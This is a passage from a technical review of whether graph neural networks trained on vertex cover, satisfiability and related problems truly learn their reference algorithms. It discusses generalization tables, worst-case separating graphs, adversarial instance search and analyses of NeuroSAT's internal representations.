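| Vertex cover: GIN | 0.987 | 1.097 | 1.109 | 1.116 |
| Vertex cover: primal-dual network, optimal answers only | 1.142 | 1.110 | 1.091 | 1.095 |
| Vertex cover: primal-dual network, algorithm's steps only | 0.995 | 1.001 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Vertex cover: full version | 0.943 | 0.966 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Set cover: optimal answers only | 1.028 | 1.010 | 1.012 | 1.006 |
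| Set cover: algorithm's steps only | 1.008 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| Set cover: full version | 0.979 | 0.947 | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| Hitting set: optimal answers only | 1.047 | 1.049 | 1.065 | 1.256 |
| Hitting set: algorithm's steps only | 1.002 | 0.994 | 1.005 | 1.053 |
| Hitting set: full version | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 1.027 |

GIN looks like a clear case of a fitted rule, because its solutions are slightly better than the reference algorithm's at the training size and about 12% worse at 1,024 vertices. Nearly all of that decline comes between 16 and 64 vertices, and its ratio hardly changes from 64 to 1,024. On vertex cover, the primal-dual network trained without the algorithm's steps even improves as the graphs grow, from 1.142 to 1.095. So a ratio that stays flat as graphs grow does not by itself indicate that a network has learned the reference algorithm. It also matters how high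 the ratio is and how it changes just above the training size.

The version trained only on the algorithm's steps is the most likely to have copied the algorithm. On vertex cover, its covers weigh on average within 1% of the algorithm's at every graph size. This average doesn't show whether the two return the same covers, because it would also result if the network's covers were 3% lighter than the algorithm's on half of the graphs and 3% heavier on the other half.

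The other two problems show that this kind of training does not reliably produce a copy of the algorithm. On set cover, the steps-only version's ratio falls to 0.975 at 1,024 vertices, which means its solutions are better than the algorithm's. The spread is only 0.002, so the difference is not noise. On hitting set, the ratio rises to 1.053, possibly because He and Vitercik used a variant that adds one element at a time, so larger instances take many more steps and errors have more chances to build up. Neither drift is visible at 16 vertices, where the ratios are 1.008 and 1.002.

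The full version has the best ratios on all three problems, but it is the weakest evidence that a network has learned the primal-dual algorithm. On vertex cover it beats the algorithm by nearly 6% at the training size and by about 4% at 1,024 vertices, so it must be computing a different function from the algorithm at every size tested. The improvement generalizes to larger graphs, but the ratios do not show what procedure produces it.

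The algorithm's steps still seem to have helped, since without them the same network does worse at every size on all three problems. When He and Vitercik replaced the minimum in the first message with an average, the vertex cover ratio at 1,024 vertices rose from 0.957 to 1.126, which is worse than GIN's. With a maximum, it rose to 1.007. These results are good evidence that building a network around an algorithm's operations helps it generalize, which is a weaker claim than that the trained network performs those operations.

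He and Vitercik also compared solutions with the optimum on RB graphs, a family of random graphs designed to be hard for vertex cover. Their network, still trained only on 16-vertex preferential-attachment graphs, had approximation ratios of 1.029 and 1.020 on two sets of these graphs called RB200 and RB500. The primal-dual algorithm had 1.058 and 1.056. The network's excess over the optimum was therefore half the algorithm's on the first set and just over a third on the second. On RB500 it came close to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which reached 1.019 when stopped after one or two seconds. These results are impressive for a network trained on such small graphs. The algorithm was also only about 6% above the optimum, so both methods did far better than the factor of 2 that the guarantee allows.

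### Graphs from other families

He and Vitercik also tested family shift on vertex cover, using four kinds of graph absent from the training set. At 1,024 vertices, the full version's ratios to reference were 0.993 on random graphs, 0.998 on linked stars, 0.966 on lobsters (trees with short branches along a backbone) and 0.961 on graphs described as planar (drawable without crossing edges). The network matched or beat the algorithm on average in every family, but some of these tests were much easier to pass than others.

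The random graphs were dense, with edge probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. The optimal cover included 71% of the vertices at size 16 and 88% at size 64. At 1,024 vertices and an edge probability of 0.5, the largest independent set has about 15 members. Since the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to about 512, leaving out 15 vertices reduces the total by at most about 3%. Any two valid covers therefore have nearly the same weight, and a network that selected every vertex would have a ratio of at most about 1.03. The network did better at the smaller sizes, which are more informative, scoring 0.934 at both 32 and 64 vertices.

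The star graphs consist of one to five stars connected by a few extra edges. The best cover contains little more than the stars' centres, which made up 8% of the vertices at size 64, and many rules can find it. The network's ratio rose steadily towards 1 as these graphs grew, from 0.966 to 0.998, probably because the algorithm also found nearly optimal covers, which left little to improve.

The lobsters and the planar graphs leave more room for mistakes, since their optimal covers contain about 40% and 60% of the vertices, and the network kept an advantage of 3% to 4% throughout. But the planar graphs were probably planar only at small sizes. He and Vitercik drew random graphs in which every vertex has three neighbours, stopping when one was planar or after 100 attempts. Large random graphs like these are almost never planar, so the bigger test graphs were presumably ordinary sparse random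 graphs, on which any fixed local rule should have a steady ratio as the graphs grow.

The shift was milder for set cover and hitting set, where each set or element had three or eight random links instead of the five used in training. At the largest size, the set cover ratios were 0.922 and 0.943. The hitting set ratios were 1.005 and 1.014, no worse than the 1.027 on the training family.

### Where learned solvers stand now

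The reference algorithm is a modest baseline, and recent benchmarks use stronger ones. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) compared learned and classical methods for independent set. They favored the learned methods by training them, in most cases, on 4,000 graphs of the same size and type as the test graphs. KaMIS, a classical solver that combines greedy choices, local search and rules for shrinking the graph, still performed best in almost every comparison, running on a single processor thread.

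The learned methods came close to KaMIS on small, sparse graphs but fell further behind as the graphs became larger or denser. On graphs with 1,000 vertices and an average degree of 10, KaMIS found independent sets of 316 vertices on average, the learned method LwD 311, and the degree-based greedy algorithm 303. On graphs with 3,000 vertices and an average degree of 100, KaMIS averaged 201.5, LwD 190.8, and the greedy algorithm 183.6. DIFUSCO, a learned method that generates the whole solution at once, averaged 171.4 on these larger graphs.

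The choice of problem also greatly affects the ratio, as those last figures show. The vertices outside an independent set always form a vertex cover, so the same solution can be scored either way. DIFUSCO's solution is 15% smaller than KaMIS's as an independent set, but only 1% larger as a vertex cover (about 2,829 vertices against 2,798). A method with a vertex cover ratio of 1.01 on a dense graph may therefore still do worse than a simple greedy algorithm.

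Some graphs were too large for Wu and colleagues to train a method called DiffUCO on, so they used versions trained on other graphs. On sparse preferential-attachment graphs of 3,000 vertices, in which each new vertex brings five edges, DiffUCO found sets within 0.4% of the size of KaMIS's. But when each new vertex brought 50 edges, it found only 142 vertices, compared with 370 for KaMIS and 335 for the greedy algorithm.

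Wu and colleagues also compared one method, LTFT, step by step with the greedy algorithm, the simplest algorithm in the benchmark. LTFT picks one vertex at a time. On most of the denser random graphs, it chose a vertex of the smallest remaining degree in more than 85% of its steps, as the greedy algorithm would. Its solutions on these graphs were also about as large as the greedy algorithm's, but the matching steps are stronger evidence that the two methods work similarly.

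On still larger graphs, memory becomes a problem as well as quality. *LoRe* (2026), which introduces a way to reduce the computation in such solvers, compares DIFUSCO with KaMIS. DIFUSCO found independent sets of 108 and 126 vertices on graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 vertices, where KaMIS found 157 and 169. At 20,000 vertices, DIFUSCO ran out of memory on a processor with 96 gigabytes. The version with reduced computation ran at that size and found a set of 140 vertices.

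Results were similar for satisfiability. Skenderi and colleagues trained networks on instances with up to 256 variables, and during testing they increased the number of rounds in proportion to the number of variables. Even at the sizes used in training, the network QuerySAT solved 67% of the solvable 4-SAT instances, while the best classical heuristic solved 95%. For 3-SAT the figures were 92% and nearly 100%. The networks' success rates had dropped at 1,024 variables, while those of the classical methods remained stable as instances grew. At that size, QuerySAT took an average of 134 seconds per 3-SAT instance, and the classical heuristic took less than two.

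## Which test graphs can tell one algorithm from another?

A test cannot tell two algorithms apart if they give the same answers on every graph in it. Unlike breadth-first search, for example, depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next. On most graphs the two reach some vertices from different neighbours. But Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues point out in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) that they give identical answers on trees, where there is only one route to each vertex. A network that matches breadth-first search on a tree with a million vertices may therefore have learned depth-first search instead. Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford return the same paths on every graph where no edge has a negative length and the shortest paths are unique, and differ only in their intermediate steps.

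Approximation algorithms for the same problem usually disagree somewhere, and their textbook worst cases are a good place to look.

### A graph that defeats the greedy algorithm

An obvious alternative to the 2-approximation for vertex cover is the degree-based greedy rule, which repeatedly takes the vertex with the most uncovered edges. A network could easily learn something like it from small graphs, where it tends to give good covers, but its approximation ratio has no constant upper bound. The following example is a slightly trimmed version of the standard one in *Approximation Algorithms* (Oveis Gharan, 2018).

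The graph has *k* left vertices and, for each *i* from 2 to *k*, a group of ⌊*k*/*i*⌋ right vertices (*k*/*i* rounded down). Each vertex in group *i* has edges to *i* left vertices, and no two vertices in the same group share a neighbour. With *k* = 8, the groups have 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 vertices, for a total of 12 right vertices and 20 vertices in all.

Each left vertex has at most one neighbour in each of the seven groups, so it starts with at most seven edges. The vertex in group 8 has eight, so greedy takes it first. That leaves the left vertices with at most six uncovered edges each, while the vertex in group 7 still has seven, so greedy takes that one next. Greedy continues this way down to group 2, taking all 12 right vertices. The eight left vertices are also a cover, and no smaller cover exists because pairing every left vertex with a different right neighbour gives a matching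 of eight edges.

Greedy's ratio is 12/8 = 1.5, which is bad but proves little. A 2-approximation may return up to 16 vertices on this graph, so a network that returned 12 could be following either rule. On larger graphs of the same kind the two come apart:

| Left vertices (= OPT) | All vertices | Greedy's cover | Most that a 2-approximation can return | Greedy's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 12 | 16 | 1.50 |
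| 16 | 50 | 34 | 32 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 482 | 382 | 200 | 3.82 |
| 1,000 | 7,069 | 6,069 | 2,000 | 6.07 |

The 50-vertex graph is the first in the series on which greedy's cover is more than twice the optimum. The ratio then grows like the logarithm of *k*. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia's *CS420+500*, greedy's cover is at most about log *n* times the optimum on any graph with *n* vertices, so no graph is much worse for greedy than these.

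A network that returns more than 200 vertices on the 482-vertex graph is not running a 2-approximation. If it returns 200 or fewer, it is not running greedy, though it could be running some third rule. The two rules give increasingly different results as this kind of graph grows, so larger graphs make it easier to tell them apart. Larger sparse random graphs don't help, because each local rule keeps a nearly constant ratio on them.

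On a graph with 20 vertices, the primal-dual algorithm from the previous section can return a cover close in size to greedy's, even though the two follow different rules. Let all weights be 1, and let each group take the left vertices in order, so that the two vertices of group 3 have edges to left vertices 1–3 and 4–6. The primal-dual algorithm then returns 11 vertices, and greedy returns 12. Both begin with the vertices of groups 8 and 7, but by then the primal-dual algorithm has also subtracted weight from the left vertices for their edges. Six of them have less than a tenth of their weight left, and they all enter the cover in the next round. Greedy doesn't track remaining weights and goes on taking right vertices. The ratio of greedy's cover size to the reference algorithm's is 12/11, or 1.09, on this graph, but at least 1.91 on the graph with 482 vertices.

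### Graphs that defeat the reference algorithm

A network that has learned an algorithm should also fail where the algorithm does. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS 787* give the complete bipartite graph as a worst case for the matching-based 2-approximation. If the graph has *m* vertices on each side, with every possible edge between the sides and none within them, the algorithm returns all 2*m* vertices, although one side is enough. Greedy finds the optimum. After its first pick, the remaining vertices on that side each have one more uncovered edge than those on the other side, so it keeps picking from the same side.

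This graph is useless for testing a message-passing network whose vertices all start with the same numbers. Like the two ends of the four-vertex path, its vertices are indistinguishable to the network, which therefore returns all of them or none. Giving the graph unequal weights solves this problem.

On a star graph with a hub of weight 5.5 and three leaves of weights 1, 2 and 3, the primal-dual algorithm can charge the hub up to 5.5/3 ≈ 1.83 for each edge in the first round. The charges are 1, 1.83 and 1.83, and the lightest leaf enters the cover. The hub then has 0.83 of its weight left and the middle leaf has 0.17. The middle leaf enters in the second round and the hub in the third. The cover weighs 1 + 2 + 5.5 = 8.5, which is 1.55 times the weight of the optimal cover, the hub alone.

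Greedy by degree takes only the hub, which is the optimal cover, with weight 5.5. A greedy rule that repeatedly takes the vertex with the lowest weight per uncovered edge takes the three leaves instead, for a total weight of 6. Three plausible rules therefore give three different covers on a graph of four vertices. A network that returns a cover of weight 8.5 has reproduced a mistake that we would not expect from a rule fitted to good covers. He and Vitercik's steps-only network should make this mistake if it is a faithful copy, while their full version might well avoid it.

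The ratio approaches 2 if there are more leaves, their weights rise slowly, and the hub weighs slightly less than all of them together.

Both constructions have a known OPT and, like the earlier graphs with a built-in answer, are easy to solve exactly. But these graphs are meant to distinguish between specific rules, and an easy graph does that as well as a hard one if the rules give different results on it.

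### Changes that should make no difference

Some tests, such as rescaling the weights, do not need a worst-case graph. If every weight in the star is ten times larger, the primal-dual algorithm chooses the same vertices, and their total weight and OPT both rise tenfold. A network trained only on weights between 0 and 1 may choose different vertices, which would show that, unlike the algorithm, it depends on the scale of its training data.

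Mahdavi and colleagues found a failure of this type in depth-first search. Their task requires an order on the vertices, which the usual input format supplies as evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. A network that was perfect on 16-vertex graphs failed on other 16-vertex graphs of the same kind when their numbers lay between 0 and 0.25, as they would for the first quarter of a 64-vertex graph. Part of a network's apparent failure on larger graphs can therefore come from how those graphs are encoded. They partly corrected the problem by training with randomly spaced numbers, which raised accuracy on 64-vertex graphs from 25% to 32%.

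Researchers can also compare individual decisions instead of only the total cost, as Wu and colleagues did for independent set. Ties complicate the comparison. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) notes that networks usually learn to return a single solution even when several are correct, as with shortest paths, and introduces a method for sampling several solutions and checking each. For the matching-based algorithm, the equivalent check is whether the algorithm could have picked the network's edge, even if it picked a different one in a particular run. Using distinct weights avoids many ties.

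High agreement on single decisions can also be misleading. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network to find minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect a whole graph, with Prim's algorithm as the reference. In one test, the network was correct on 86% of the vertices, but it got every vertex right on only 4% of the graphs.

### Varying size and family separately

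The most common tests change other properties of the graphs along with their size. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), a standard collection of 30 textbook algorithms, trains networks on inputs of 16 vertices and tests them on inputs of 64. Most of its graphs are random, and Mahdavi and colleagues report that the edge probability is usually 0.5. At that probability, the average degree rises from 7.5 in training to 31.5 in testing, so a drop in accuracy could come from the larger size or the higher degree.

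Mahdavi and colleagues tested size and degree separately, using random graphs in which every vertex has the same degree. In the size test, the number of vertices rose from 16 in training to 32 in testing, with the degree fixed at 4. In the degree test, all graphs had 32 vertices, and the degree rose from 4 in training to 8 in testing. A third test changed both. The table gives the percentage of test graphs on which the network was right about every vertex.

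| Algorithm | Size changed | Degree changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Bellman–Ford | 87.5 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| Topological sort | 52.0 | 81.0 | 54.1 |
| Depth-first search | 3.7 | 81.6 | 0.1 |
| Prim's algorithm | 53.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Networks trained on depth-first search perform very poorly when the graphs double in size, but fairly well when the degree doubles. The reverse is true for Prim's algorithm. A test that changed both size and degree at once would give bad results for both algorithms without revealing that the causes differ. These networks were trained only on final answers, so the results don't show how networks trained on the algorithms' intermediate steps would perform.

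*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), an early work in which networks did learn from each step, changed the training family instead. It compared networks trained on 20-vertex random graphs with networks trained on 20-vertex trees, and tested both on 100-vertex graphs of seven families. On the random test graphs, both predicted perfectly which vertices a search had reached. Average accuracy in predicting the neighbour from which the shortest path arrives was 96% after training on random graphs and 91% after training on trees. Trees were a surprisingly adequate training set, perhaps because breadth-first and depth-first search reach vertices in a different order even on trees, so a network trained on the steps can distinguish the two algorithms.

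Tests on random graphs alone can also fail to detect a simple shortcut. One task in the CLRS benchmark is to find bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of the graph. Mahdavi and colleagues' best network scored 98% on this task. They then noticed that nearly all the bridges in the test graphs lay on chains of vertices hanging off a large connected piece. Labeling the edges on such chains as bridges would therefore score well on these graphs, without any check of whether removing an edge disconnects the graph.

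To rule this out, they generated 1,000 pairs of graphs. The first graph in each pair consists of two random communities joined by a single edge, which is a bridge. The second adds another edge between the communities, so the original edge is no longer a bridge. The network was right about the original edge in both graphs for only seven pairs, whereas random guessing would have been right for about 250. This suggests that the network nearly always gave the same answer for both graphs, as it would if it judged the edge only by its surroundings.

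This is a very good separating test. The two graphs are almost identical, so a difference in size, density or family cannot explain the result, and the correct answer changes for a reason that only the real algorithm would detect.

Georgiev, Lio and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Erdos-Renyi*, tested a leading model on several families of graphs. They concluded that the field relies too heavily on Erdős–Rényi graphs, the ordinary random graphs of the earlier sections, to assess generalization. They found it difficult to train a network to generalize to every family at once. When the target was a single family, it helped to choose training graphs using a measure of distance that compares the tree-like neighbourhoods around the graphs' vertices. This improves results, but it makes the test less informative about the algorithm because it brings the training graphs closer to the test graphs.

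Newer benchmarks are better in this respect. *GraphBench* draws its graphs from six generators and uses graphs with 16 vertices for training and 128 for testing, with additional tests at up to 512. The position paper *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, 2026) still describes current evaluation as too narrow. It calls for benchmarks that explicitly control other kinds of difficulty, including the graph's sparsity and shape, the number of steps the algorithm needs and the input format.

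### Searching for a network's own failures

Textbook worst cases show whether a network shares a known algorithm's failures. A network may also have failures of its own, and finding them requires a search. The search repeatedly changes an instance and needs the correct answer for each version, and running an exact solver every time would be slow.

*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), by Geisler and colleagues, solves this problem for satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem by using changes whose effect on the answer is easy to prove. If one solution to a formula is known, adding or removing terms in its constraints keeps the formula satisfiable as long as that solution still makes at least one term true in each constraint. Removing terms from an unsatisfiable formula's constraints, or adding constraints, leaves it unsatisfiable.

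For the travelling salesman problem, the change is to add a city *Z*. Suppose *P* and *Q* are neighbours on an optimal tour, and no other pair of cities gives a shorter detour through *Z*. Then inserting *Z* between them gives an optimal tour of the larger graph. Removing *Z* from any tour of the larger graph shortens it by at least this detour and leaves a tour of the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum. So every tour that includes *Z* is at least as long as the old optimum plus the detour, which is the length of the tour with *Z* between *P* and *Q*.

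Geisler and colleagues then searched for the permitted changes that did the most damage to several trained networks, including NeuroSAT, a message-passing network for satisfiability. Small changes made the networks fail. In image recognition, researchers often find that making a network more robust to such changes reduces its accuracy. Geisler and colleagues argue that this need not happen here, because the altered instances have provably correct answers, and a sufficiently expressive network could in principle get them all right. The failures therefore reflect flaws in what the networks had learned rather than ambiguity in the questions.

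The same idea works for vertex cover and extends the earlier construction built from separate edges. One can start from any small graph with a known optimal cover and add vertices and edges. OPT stays the same, however large the graph becomes, as long as every new edge touches that cover.

Another approach doesn't require knowing OPT. *ROCO* (Lu et al., 2023) changes instances only in ways that cannot make the best possible cost worse. For example, deleting an edge from a graph can never increase the size of the smallest cover, so if a solver's cover gets larger after the deletion, the solver has done worse relative to the optimum. Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of solver and problem, and even Gurobi, a commercial solver, lost more than 20% in solution quality under a time limit. But approximation algorithms can also do worse on a graph with fewer edges, so a larger cover does not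 by itself show that a network departs from its reference algorithm. One has to run the reference algorithm on both graphs too.

Search is much better than random sampling at finding bad cases. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) used general-purpose optimization software to search for instances on which exact solvers are slow. The fastest of three solvers took 12 seconds on the hardest satisfiability formula they found. A typical random formula of the same format took about 0.01 seconds, and the hardest found by random sampling with the same number of attempts took 0.47 seconds. They suggest that every experimental paper on a solver should report the hardest instance found by such a search. They measured running time, but the method works with any number that researchers can measure reproducibly, so the ratio of a network's objective value to the reference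 algorithm's would also work.

An instance that is hard for one solver can be easy for another. Fravel and colleagues evolved a small scheduling instance to be hard for the solver CP-SAT, which took 18.2 seconds to solve it, while a competing solver took only 0.33 seconds. If a network and its reference algorithm work in the same way, instances that are bad for one should tend to be bad for the other. One can therefore test the match by searching for instances that are bad for the network and running the algorithm on them. The test needs a control for chance, because an instance may be hard only with particular random seeds. One of Fravel and colleagues' travelling salesman instances took nearly 10 seconds with the seeds used in the search and 1.3 seconds with new ones. For a trained network, the equivalent precaution is to repeat the test on copies trained with other seeds.

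A single bad instance is also less useful than a family that can grow, like the one that defeats greedy. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) searched for such families by having a language model write and improve short programs that generate bad instances for known heuristics. They then simplified the best programs by hand and proved what they could about them. One of the heuristics was for a puzzle about placing fuel canisters around a circular road so that a car can complete the circuit with a small tank. The worst known ratio was 2, the limit according to a published conjecture. The language model's programs produced a ratio of 3.05, and the hand-improved version reached 4.65.

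The method in that result was explicit and people had studied it, yet its known worst case was off by more than a factor of two. A network's weights are much harder to analyse than a written algorithm, so failing to find an instance on which a network does badly is weak evidence that none exists.

Researchers can also use the instances they find as training data. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that this helped on a version of the travelling salesman problem with two objectives to minimise. At 100 cities, one network went from 0.72% behind a classical solver to 0.14% ahead of it. But once a network has trained on one type of adversarial instance, passing a test on that type is much weaker evidence that it has learned an approximation algorithm, because it may have learned an exception for those instances.

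### A different rule or an imprecise copy?

A network that fails on a separating graph is not fully equivalent to the reference algorithm. It might be following another rule, or it might be carrying out the algorithm's steps with small numerical errors, and these problems call for different remedies.

A wrong answer is often a clue to which algorithm the network has learned. On the 482-vertex graph, a network that returns exactly the 382 vertices on the right side is almost certainly taking high-degree vertices first. A network that returns 210 vertices, including most of the left side and a scattering of others, also exceeds the limit of 200, but it looks more like a 2-approximation that makes occasional mistakes.

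It also helps to vary how close the decision is. In the star with leaves of weight 1, 2 and 3, the primal-dual algorithm takes the two lighter leaves and the hub for any hub weight between 5 and 6. A network that has learned this algorithm imprecisely should do the same at 5.5 and err only near the ends of the range, such as at 5.02 or 5.98, where a small error in the charges changes the outcome. A network that takes only the hub throughout the range is following a different rule. Researchers have similarly varied the difficulty of test graphs by hiding cliques of different sizes in random graphs.

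Small errors should also build up over many rounds, particularly when a network repeats a learned step more often than it did in training. The copies of a breadth-first search network that failed in Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's experiments fit this description, since they were exact for some number of steps before they went wrong. The bridge-finding network doesn't, because its errors on the paired graphs were nearly universal and the question had a clear-cut answer. This suggests that it learned a different rule.

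Greater numerical precision or further training on the algorithm's steps may correct a network that has learned the algorithm imprecisely, but a network that follows another rule needs training graphs on which that rule fails. The distinction matters little to someone who needs a cover within twice the optimum, because a cover of 210 vertices exceeds that limit in either case.

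## What did researchers find when they also looked inside the network?

Tests on separating graphs can show which rule a network's answers follow, but only for the graphs tested. Researchers have also studied the vectors that a network computes on the way to its answer, and the weights that produce them, in networks trained on satisfiability, maximum clique and shortest paths. All of these networks worked, at least partly, beyond their training graphs.

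### Solutions hidden in NeuroSAT's vectors

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, one of the networks that Geisler and colleagues later attacked with small changes. Its input is a list of constraints, called clauses. Each clause contains several literals, which are variables or their negations, and holds if at least one of its literals is true. NeuroSAT's graph has a node for every literal and every clause, with an edge between each clause and the literals in it. In each round, the network updates each clause's vector using the vectors of its literals, then updates each literal's vector using those of its clauses and of the opposite literal. After the last round, a readout function turns each literal's vector into a number, and the average of these numbers determines whether the network answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

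That one-bit answer was also the only training signal. The training formulas came in pairs that differed in a single literal, one satisfiable and the other not. Superficial statistics are useless for telling such formulas apart, as with the paired bridge graphs in the previous section. The network was trained on formulas with up to 40 variables, using 26 rounds, but it solved formulas with up to 200 variables when it ran for hundreds or thousands of rounds. It also solved formulas that encode other problems, including vertex cover, on small random graphs.

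On satisfiable formulas that the network classified correctly, the vectors representing the literals separated into two clusters. Setting one cluster to true and the other to false often satisfied every clause, although no training example had included a solution. This adds a great deal to the size test because a satisfying assignment proves that the formula is satisfiable, whereas a correct answer of "satisfiable" could be a lucky guess. The network produces no comparable proof for unsatisfiable formulas.

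Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, tested whether the clusters were only a by-product. They removed the readout from a simplified version of NeuroSAT and instead classified formulas by how clearly the two clusters separated, and accuracy stayed at 85%. The network therefore seems to predict satisfiability by searching for a solution.

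### Two known methods that fit the same network

Hůla and colleagues compared this search with two known methods. One is semidefinite programming, on which the Goemans–Williamson algorithm for Max-Cut relies. A closely related algorithm tries to satisfy as many two-literal clauses as possible. It gives each variable $x_i$ a number $y_i$ and gives the value "true" a number $y_0$, each either 1 or −1. A variable is true if its number equals $y_0$. The clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$" then has the value

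$$\frac{3 + y_0y_1 + y_0y_2 - y_1y_2}{4}$$

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The sum over all clauses is the number of satisfied clauses, and maximising it is NP-hard. The algorithm therefore replaces each number with a vector of length 1 and each product with an inner product, which is 1 for identical vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A solver can find the best vectors in polynomial time, to any desired precision. A random plane through the origin then divides the vectors, and the variables on the same side as $y_0$ become true. On average, the result satisfies at least 0.878 times as many clauses as the best assignment.

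For the three clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "not $x_1$" and "not $x_2$", the best assignments satisfy two. The best vectors $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ point in three directions 120 degrees apart and give a sum of 2.125. Every assignment is also a permitted choice of vectors, so no assignment can exceed 2.125. Because this is less than three, the method has proved that the formula is unsatisfiable.

The other method, belief propagation, estimates the share of satisfying assignments in which each variable is true. Variables and clauses exchange messages on a graph much like NeuroSAT's until the estimates settle. The estimates are exact if the graph has no loops and approximate otherwise. To get an assignment, one fixes the variables whose estimates are closest to 0 or 1, simplifies the formula and runs belief propagation again, a procedure called decimation.

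To test the first comparison, Hůla and colleagues ran the network on several hundred random formulas with two-literal clauses and computed the semidefinite sum from its vectors after each round. The network has no vector for "true", so they used the average vector of the literals that ended up true. The sum rose over the rounds and levelled off below the optimum found by a semidefinite solver. When they started the solver from the network's final vectors, the gap closed in most cases. In one example, the inner products with the vector for "true" changed the most, so their estimate of that vector may explain part of the gap.

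A rising sum is weak evidence that the network is doing semidefinite programming in particular. Once the vectors form two opposite clusters, the sum is the number of satisfied clauses, so it would rise under any method that gradually improves an assignment. There are also signs that the network works differently. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) found that related networks can get stuck, or reach different solutions from different random starting vectors, whereas a semidefinite program has no local optima worse than the global one. The proof of the factor 0.878 needs vectors whose sum is at least OPT, and a search that can get stuck may not find them.

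The comparison with belief propagation led to practical improvements. Hůla and colleagues ran the network from many random starts. They also used a literal's closeness to the average "true" or "false" vector to estimate its value, fixed the variables with the clearest estimates, and ran the network again. The table gives the percentage of satisfiable formulas solved. The network was trained on random formulas with 5 to 40 variables.

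| Formulas (average number of variables) | Plain belief propagation | Network, 1 start | Network, 32 starts | Network, 16 starts and decimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (40) | 42.3 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Latin squares, 9×9 (197) | 15.0 | 47.5 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Logical circuits (131) | 0.5 | 85.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Sudoku (246) | 6.0 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 51.5 |

Most of the improvement on Sudoku came from the extra starts. Extra starts would help almost any search with a random starting point, and decimation would help any search whose vectors show which variables are settled, so neither gain shows that the network runs belief propagation. Plain belief propagation also did much worse than the network on all four kinds of formula. Hůla and colleagues acknowledge that the precise mechanism is still unknown. The network loosely resembles both semidefinite programming and belief propagation,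 but these are very different methods, so the resemblance does not show that it learned either one.

### A third account of NeuroSAT

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables, up to 50 times the largest training size. The literals' vectors have 128 entries, but a single direction accounts for about 90% of their variation. The sign of a literal's position along this direction gives its current truth value. Its distance from zero reflects the variable's support, the number of clauses that only this variable satisfies. Flipping a variable with support 3, for example, breaks three clauses.

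After the first round, the network's assignment was exactly the majority vote, in which each variable takes the value that satisfies more of its clauses. From about round 30, the network changed fewer than two variables per round on average, and low-support variables were the most likely to change. This resembles WalkSAT, a classic local search algorithm that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables.

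This account is more specific than the other two, and some of the evidence for it comes from comparing successful and failed runs. In successful runs on dense formulas, 92% of the literals with support 3 lay in the range associated with that support, compared with 76% in runs that ended close to a solution and 61% in runs that ended far from one. The network thus tends to fail when it encodes support poorly, as one would expect if its search depends on support.

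Shoham and colleagues also tested how the vectors responded to changes in the input. They took formulas with 1,000 variables and 15 clauses per variable, in which most variables have the same value in every solution. Adding one clause that contradicted the values of three such variables made the formula unsatisfiable, and the network moved the vectors for those three, out of 1,000, into the region for support 0. A similar clause on three variables that were free to change left the formula satisfiable and had no visible effect on the vectors. The researchers judged this by eye, but the pattern was consistent across 100 plots.

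The researchers summarised their findings as a short program that starts from the majority vote, computes the support of every variable, and then keeps flipping variables with low support. They say the program captures the network's guiding principles but doesn't mirror its execution. Its main gap is the first 30 rounds, when the network flips dozens of variables per round and gets closer to a solution by principles they could not identify. WalkSAT needed about a third fewer steps with a flipping rule modelled on the network's, but the network still converged faster than either version of WalkSAT.

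Another of their experiments shows that two networks can encode the same recognisable quantities and still differ greatly in how well they search. They trained a simpler network to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors. In dense formulas, 89% of the clauses that depended on a single true literal were on the expected side of the main direction in both networks. But at 4.25 clauses per variable, the simpler network solved 16% of the satisfiable formulas, while NeuroSAT solved 43%.

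Evidence against other methods has been easier to find. The best exact solvers use clause learning, in which they respond to each dead end by adding a clause that rules out similar ones. *G4SATBench* (2023), a benchmark for such networks, includes tests on formulas with these learned clauses already added. The networks did better on these formulas than on the originals, which suggests that they do not derive the clauses themselves. *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* (2019) argues on theoretical grounds that message passing on a fixed graph cannot imitate solvers that keep changing the formula as they search. It likens such networks to WalkSAT and similar local searches.

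If the network is a local search, running it for more rounds should help on larger formulas, but only up to a point. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained a related network on formulas with up to 40 variables and ran it for up to 100 rounds. It solved 79% of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, 48% with 100, 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. An approximation ratio would mostly hide this decline, because a random assignment already satisfies about 91% of the clauses at each of these sizes.

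### Maximum clique: a ranking by degree

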